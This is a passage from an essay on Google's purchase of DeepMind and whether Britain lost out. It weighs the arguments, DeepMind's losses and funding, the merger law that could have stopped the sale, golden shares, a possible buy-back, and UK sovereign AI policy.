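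Britain has nothing else like DeepMind, but other European countries have no equivalent either, even though they never sold one. DeepMind's papers from 2020 to 2024 had more citations than those of the next seven European institutions combined, according to *Google's DeepMind leads European scoreboard in AI citations* (2024).

### The case that Britain gained

Nick Clegg was deputy prime minister when Google bought DeepMind, and neither he nor the business secretary, Vince Cable, objected. In *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*, an interview for the New Statesman, Dunn (2026) asked him whether he regretted it, and he said no. Clegg said he respected the founders' decision, and that the United States had offered them the quickest route to computing power and capital. He thought it "fantastic" that DeepMind had kept its headquarters in Britain, because its "intellectual capital"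 had stayed in London.

Dunn pointed out that the company's intellectual property belongs to Alphabet, in California. Clegg and Dunn were talking about different assets, since a researcher who leaves Google DeepMind can take years of experience to a new company nearby but cannot take the models. Clegg's point about the headquarters was stronger when he made it in April 2026 than after the change of leadership in August.

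Clegg told City AM that Britain's dependence on American technology had reached "an astonishing level of over-reliance". He blames expensive energy and a government that sided with musicians and publishers over AI developers on copyright, and says these are why nobody in their right mind would train a large language model in Britain. If he is right, a British-owned DeepMind would have trained its models abroad, within reach of another government. This is a serious problem for the champion argument, because Britain would then have been exposed in a crisis even if DeepMind had remained British-owned.

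Clegg has an interest in this debate. He was Facebook's most senior lobbyist until 2025 and is now a director of Nscale, a company that builds data centres in Britain. But Hassabis also said in *The Future of AI* (2026), a public conversation with the computer scientist Wendy Hall, that Britain's energy was the most expensive in the Western world and that this directly raised the cost of running AI.

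The best-documented benefit of the sale is Google's money, which covered DeepMind's heavy losses for years. Even the Bloomberg columnist who laments Britain's loss of DeepMind accepts that an independent company might have struggled to sustain its research culture for so long. Much of the money went on salaries in London. Hassabis told the same audience that DeepMind had brought thousands of top researchers to Britain, and that many had left after five or ten years to start companies nearby, because by then they had families and liked the city. Large American companies followed DeepMind to London and opened their own offices.

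Hassabis has a reason to think well of the sale, and an independent DeepMind would also have trained people, though probably fewer unless it had found another backer as generous as Google. Some of the new companies are not British-owned. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* praises Isomorphic Labs, which launched from DeepMind in 2021 to design drugs with AI, but Isomorphic is an Alphabet company.

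London may have gained more research expertise than management experience from DeepMind. In Sifted's *'We're responsible for the survival of Apple'* (2024), Hauser said that Europe lacked people who had run billion-dollar technology businesses and were willing to join start-ups, and that keeping large technology companies in the region would produce such people. He was speaking of Europe in general, and DeepMind does not fit his argument neatly. It trained many researchers, but the people who sold Google's products and ran its main businesses were mostly in California. The Bloomberg columnist argues that well-paid jobs tend to be located near the most senior executives. If so, London's share of those jobs could fall now that Kavukcuoglu runs the lab from Mountain View.

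Defenders of the sale can point most proudly to AlphaFold, the work for which Hassabis shared a Nobel prize and which Google's backing helped make possible. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) presents the sale as one of the pivotal moments in business history. DeepMind shared AlphaFold's results openly, which London Review of Books' *T for Transformer* calls "an extraordinary gift to humanity". An independent company that was short of cash might have charged for them. But biologists in other countries benefited as much as those in Britain, so AlphaFold shows that the sale was good for science but is only weak evidence that it was good for Britain in particular.

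Under the December 2025 agreement, British scientists are to receive priority access to several of Google DeepMind's scientific tools, including AlphaGenome, for analysing DNA, and WeatherNext, for forecasting the weather. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, is to have priority technical access to the lab's most capable models. Other countries may not have such terms, and the lab's history in London presumably helped ministers obtain them.

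However, the non-binding agreement lasts only 36 months and creates no financial commitments. Hassabis signed it as chief executive of Google DeepMind, a post that Google abolished eight months later. He says he told Emmanuel Macron, the French president, that countries "cannot be world champions at regulation only" and need leading companies if they want a seat at the table. To the extent that Britain's seat depends on Google DeepMind, Britain needs Google's consent to keep it.

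### What 1 per cent of Alphabet would be worth

The Bloomberg columnist also estimated the value Britain missed out on. Alphabet was worth about $400 billion when it bought DeepMind, according to the column in ThePrint, and has since added roughly $4 trillion. If DeepMind accounts for just 1 per cent of Alphabet's current value, it is worth about $44 billion, or around £33 billion at the column's exchange rate. That is some 80 times what Google paid, and would put DeepMind in the top quarter of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock market.

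The 1 per cent figure is the columnist's assumption, and the columnist admitted that it was hard to say how much of Alphabet's growth came from Hassabis and his colleagues. Investors cannot buy shares in Google DeepMind alone, and its work earns money mainly through products that other parts of Google also build and sell.

Google paid about $660 million for DeepMind, around 0.17 per cent of its own value at the time. If DeepMind had only grown in line with Alphabet, it would now be worth about $7 billion. For it to be worth the assumed $44 billion, its share of Alphabet's value must have risen sixfold. This is quite possible, given how much Google now depends on Gemini, and the true share could be well above 1 per cent.

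Even if DeepMind accounts for $44 billion of Alphabet's value, Britain did not lose $44 billion. Google supplied the computers and years of funding, and Google Brain's researchers helped build Gemini, so part of that value is a return on what Google put in. An independent DeepMind would have had to sell shares to pay for computers and researchers, and its early investors had come largely from California and Hong Kong. A London listing would not have kept all the profits in Britain either, since foreigners can own London-listed shares. Britain would have gained chiefly through tax, jobs and whatever shares British people and pension funds held.

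A proper estimate would start with what Britain would have gained in those ways from an independent DeepMind, then subtract what it received from the sale and from twelve years of Google's spending in London. The result could be very large, because investors now value OpenAI and Anthropic, which never sold themselves to a larger company, at many times $44 billion. It could also be negative, if DeepMind would have run out of money before building anything people would pay for.

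## Could DeepMind have stayed independent?

Anyone who says that Britain lost something in 2014 must be assuming an alternative in which other investors paid for DeepMind's research, ministers stopped the sale, or the state took a stake in the company.

### What independence would have cost

Hogarth estimated in 2018 that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars since 2014 to carry out a similar plan. He thought that was feasible in that year's booming market. In 2014, however, investors were not yet used to putting such sums into companies without revenue, and the Japanese technology group SoftBank had not yet launched its giant Vision Fund.

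DeepMind kept filing accounts in Britain after the sale, so his estimate can be checked. Business Insider reported the figures for 2016 and 2017. Bloomberg reported those for the next two years in *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* and *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020). Adding each year's revenue to its loss gives a rough cost.

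| Year | Revenue | Loss | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40.3m | £126.6m | £167m |
| 2017 | £54.4m | £281.9m | £336m |
| 2018 | £102.8m | £470.2m | £573m |
| 2019 | £265.5m | £476.6m | £742m |
| Total | £463.0m | £1,355.3m | £1,818m |

The first two losses are before tax and the last two are probably after it, but this makes little difference to the total.

Hogarth's figure was too low. It covered 2014 through the first months of 2018, but DeepMind's losses for 2016 and 2017 alone come to about $530 million. DeepMind's revenue came largely from research for other parts of Alphabet, which an independent DeepMind might not have sold to anyone. Without that revenue, its losses for those two years would have been about $650 million.

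Alphabet lent DeepMind much of this money. At the end of 2018 DeepMind owed £1.04 billion, including £883 million to Alphabet, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. Alphabet's Google Ireland unit later waived repayment and interest on a £1.1 billion loan, whereas an outside lender would have wanted repayment or ownership of the company. Adding the waiver to the losses would count much of the same money twice.

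On the other hand, DeepMind spent more with a rich owner than it needed to survive. Its accounts show staff costs of £398 million in 2018, about 70 per cent of the total, and a start-up can pay people partly in shares. OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, spent about $30 million in 2017, less than a tenth of DeepMind's costs that year. Some of DeepMind's famous work also did not need Google's data centres. The standard multi-machine version of AlphaGo described in *Nature* in January 2016 played on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. A well-funded start-up could have rented that much hardware, although training AlphaGo and running the experiments that failed cost more.

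DeepMind could have stayed independent for some years as a smaller laboratory if it had kept its staff while Google and Facebook were offering them more.

British investors would have struggled to fund anything larger. London's technology companies together raised between $1 billion and $1.5 billion in venture capital in 2014. Balderton Capital, one of the city's main venture firms, raised a $305 million fund that year and had to spread it across many companies. In 2015 the fund manager Neil Woodford raised £800 million on the London stock market for a trust that backed young, often loss-making companies. Such a trust would have suited DeepMind, but Woodford's business collapsed in 2019, as DeepMind's costs were reaching £742 million a year.

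In 2017, Improbable, a London start-up that made software for virtual worlds, did raise $502 million in a round led by Japan's SoftBank. DeepMind already had backers in California and Hong Kong and would probably have looked abroad too, in which case it would have been independent of Google but not much more British.

Later independent laboratories also came to rely on large technology companies for money. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which also supplied its computers. Anthropic, founded in 2021, took billions from Amazon and Google. Neither company sold itself outright, and both kept their own management, which DeepMind's founders failed to secure in six years of talks with Google. But no AI laboratory had a deal like that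 in 2014. An independent DeepMind would most likely have stayed small for five years and then become dependent on an American cloud company.

### Whether ministers could have blocked the sale

In January 2014 ministers had no practical power to stop the deal. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the authorities could normally review a purchase only if it passed one of two tests. The turnover test required the target to have more than £70 million a year in UK sales, and DeepMind had almost none. The share-of-supply test required the two companies to supply the same kind of goods or services and to have a combined share of at least a quarter of the UK supply. Google easily had a quarter of internet search, but buying DeepMind did not increase its share.

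Officials had some freedom to decide what counted as a share of supply. In 2019 the competition regulator claimed the right to review the Swiss drug company Roche's purchase of Spark Therapeutics, an American gene-therapy company without British sales, partly by counting staff in Britain who worked on haemophilia treatments. It cleared that purchase, but by the same method an official in 2014 might have counted machine-learning researchers in London. That would have been a very adventurous reading at the time, and the regulator would still have had to show that Google's purchase harmed competition.

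The Act also let ministers intervene in the public interest, on grounds of national security, media plurality (a range of independent news sources) or the stability of the financial system. A deal still had to meet one of the two tests first, except under special rules for some defence contractors and media companies. The government could add a ground with Parliament's approval, as it had in 2008 so that Lloyds TSB could take over the failing bank HBOS. But a new ground for AI would not have let ministers intervene in a purchase too small to qualify for review.

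Ministers were reluctant to take new powers anyway. Three months after the DeepMind sale, the American drug company Pfizer tried to buy AstraZeneca, one of Britain's largest companies, eventually offering about £69 billion. Ministers considered a public-interest test to protect British science but did not introduce one, and AstraZeneca's board rejected the bid. They would have been even less likely to change the law for DeepMind, a company of about 75 people.

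The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, removed company size as an obstacle to review. Whatever a company's turnover, ministers can call in its purchase for review if the buyer gains control or material influence. In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, a buyer taking more than 25 per cent of a company must notify the government and wait for approval. The original rules covered AI only when it was used for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games might have fallen outside all three, but ministers can also call in deals that don't require notification.

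Ministers could review the same purchase today, but they would probably let it through. To block it, they would have to find a risk to national security, and losing tax revenue or a possible national champion does not count as one. By the end of 2024 they had blocked or unwound about half a dozen deals, all involving buyers with Chinese or Russian links.

Hogarth asked in 2018 what the government would do when a large foreign company made an offer for one of Britain's remaining AI companies. Foreign companies have since bought two of those he named. In 2024 the American investment firm Thoma Bravo bought Darktrace, which uses AI for cyber security, for $5.3 billion, and SoftBank bought the chip designer Graphcore. Ministers stopped neither sale, even though cyber security was one of the uses of AI listed in the rules.

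Ministers today would be more likely to attach conditions to the purchase than to block it. If they found a security risk, they could require Google to keep certain research in Britain or guarantee the government access to it, and they could go to court if Google didn't comply. No outside authority could enforce the conditions that DeepMind's founders set. The competition regulator also has wider powers now. Since January 2025 it has been able to review purchases by companies with at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, even when the target sells nothing similar.

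Ministers cannot use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to undo Google's purchase of DeepMind, because the Act covers only deals completed on or after 12 November 2020. If Alphabet sold DeepMind to another company, ministers could review that sale.

Even if ministers had been able to block the sale in 2014, they could not have made the founders stay at DeepMind. Google wanted the researchers above all, and it could have offered them jobs. A block might have left Britain with an independent company whose best people had gone to work for Google.

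Palitha Konara, a business lecturer at the University of Sussex, raised a different objection in ITPro's *Should we stop selling the crown jewels of tech?*. He said DeepMind's owners had chosen to sell, and entrepreneurs might stop setting up in Britain if the government interfered with such sales. Many founders and investors count on selling to a larger company, and a general ban on foreign purchases would make their shares worth less from the start. The 2021 Act has not really tested Konara's prediction, because ministers have mostly let American purchases go ahead.

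A rule covering only certain technologies would do less damage than a broader one. Hossein Yassaie, the former chief executive of the chip designer Imagination Technologies, told a Commons committee that selling some businesses would not matter, but that Britain needed controls on powerful, unique technologies that somebody could use in an unfriendly way. ITPro contrasted Britain's approach with that of the United States, where a government committee reviews foreign purchases and the authorities had blocked sales of chipmakers. But somebody has to recognise such a technology early, which would have been difficult with DeepMind, whose technology in January 2014 was a program that played seven Atari games.

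### A golden share or a buy-back

A golden share would have given the government a veto without the cost of buying the company. It is usually a single share with a face value of £1. The company's articles of association (its internal rulebook) list the decisions that need the holder's consent, which might include a takeover or a move of headquarters abroad. The holder does not run the business or take its profits. Britain created many golden shares when it privatised state companies in the 1980s, and it still has them in Rolls-Royce and the defence company BAE Systems.

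When a government privatises a company, it can keep a "golden share" that gives it a veto over certain decisions. DeepMind belonged to its founders and investors, so ministers would have had to bargain for a veto. European Union law was another obstacle while Britain was a member. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA because it restricted the free movement of capital.

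A government veto alone would have made it harder for DeepMind to raise money, because investors pay less for shares they may not be allowed to sell. To keep the company independent, the government would also have needed to put in cash, probably hundreds of millions of pounds.

Arm's history shows how quickly a government can lose the chance to intervene. SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for $32 billion and put it up for sale four years later. Hauser, Arm's co-founder, proposed that the government help bring the company home and list it on the stock market. He argued that Britain had found £500 billion to rescue its banks, so it could invest a few billion in a profitable technology company. After Nvidia's $40 billion bid for Arm collapsed, he told UKTN that the government should have taken a golden share "a long time ago" (*UK left it too late to take golden share in Arm*). By then SoftBank had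 no reason to give one away. With DeepMind, the government would have had to act before January 2014, when hardly anyone in politics had heard of the company.

Britain later tried something similar at almost exactly DeepMind's price. In 2020 the government paid about £400 million for a stake in OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company based in London, and a veto over its future sale. The senior official responsible for the spending asked ministers for a written order before going ahead, because the purchase might be poor value for money. OneWeb merged with the French company Eutelsat in 2023. The government kept its special rights, but by early 2025 its Eutelsat shares had lost most of their value. That loss would make officials wary of investing in a company like DeepMind, even though the memory of DeepMind's sale might have led them to buy into OneWeb.

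When Hogarth raised the idea of buying DeepMind back from Google, he guessed at prices of $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion. Even the lowest was more than six times the £600 million he cited for the government's new AI plan, and the highest was more than four-fifths of the annual defence budget. He found it hard to imagine Google selling DeepMind to a rival at almost any price. Parliament could have forced a sale by passing a law and paying compensation, but he did not discuss this option.

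Conservative MPs answered Hogarth's questions by bringing up British Leyland, the carmaker that the state took over in 1975 and propped up for years. Labour, he thought, was more interested in nationalising railways than in AI. An unnamed commentator raised the Conservatives' worry with ITPro, asking whether anyone would trust officials to predict Arm's business plan ten years ahead. The objection is weaker against buying back a laboratory that had already produced AlphaGo than against picking an obscure start-up in 2013. But running DeepMind would have meant choosing research projects and competing with Google for staff year after year, and British ministers had never shown much ability to do either.

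The buy-back makes less sense now, because DeepMind's British company is so closely tied to its owner. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show turnover of £1,325 million, all of it paid by other Alphabet companies for research, so the profit of £174 million does not prove that DeepMind could support itself. Other Alphabet companies directly employ the people who work there, and Google has promised in writing to keep the British company solvent for at least a year at a time. Neither of the British company's two directors is a DeepMind founder.

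A government that bought this company would get a legal entity with assets of £687 million and no outside customers. It would have to persuade the researchers to transfer, find another supplier of computers and negotiate the right to use Gemini, whose development Kavukcuoglu now leads from California. It would also have to cover administration expenses, which were £1,114 million in 2024.

### What Britain does instead

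The British government has moved from regretting past sales to funding new companies. In October 2026 it added £60 million to the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund it had launched that April, to let the fund invest more directly in promising companies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package funds chip design work in Edinburgh and gives another £120 million to the AI Security Institute.

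Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." Yet the package's new biosecurity laboratory is to receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a partnership with Google DeepMind. This is sensible if British scientists need the best models now, but it is also the dependence Narayan warned about.

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, wants ministers to be more deliberate about where they accept dependence on foreign AI. In advice sent in July 2026 and published on 19 October, it called for a national AI sovereignty plan. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reports that the council defines sovereignty as enough influence over how AI develops and is used to meet the country's goals, capture value from the technology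 and cope under pressure. By that definition, a country can have sovereignty without owning a company like DeepMind. The council wants Britain to build selected capabilities at home and keep trusted access to leading models from abroad.

Its warning was that Britain could otherwise become "a high-value AI customer". According to Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, the council recommended:

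- mapping the country's AI infrastructure
- putting one official in charge of coordinating investment decisions
- strengthening skills, research and access to data
- testing British models in public services, including health care and national security.

It suggested reserving national supercomputer time for the tests and considering an open-source British model that the Alan Turing Institute had proposed. Public contracts could give a young company the revenue that DeepMind lacked in 2014, but officials would have to choose the companies. A hospital also should not have to use a worse model because the model is British.

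The recommendation of a single coordinator addresses a real weakness. *Navigating AI Sovereignty*, a November 2025 policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, concluded that the government's approach could "not yet" give Britain real influence over the AI it uses. In 2026 the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on AI, and divided its work between two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the department's official page.

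*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an article from the technology trade association techUK, argues that control depends most on being able to check independently how a system behaves in real operating conditions, which keeping data or computers in Britain does not guarantee. The AI Security Institute already tests foreign models, and this expertise costs far less than building a rival to Gemini. It would help ministers decide which foreign systems to trust, but it would not keep those systems running if an American supplier withdrew them.

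Public money on the present scale can help a company in its first years. If the enlarged Sovereign AI Fund had existed in 2014 and invested all £560 million in DeepMind, it could have covered the laboratory's actual spending until roughly 2017. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the government's plan at £1.1 billion, about what DeepMind's British company spent in 2024. Technology executives have asked ministers for £20 billion.
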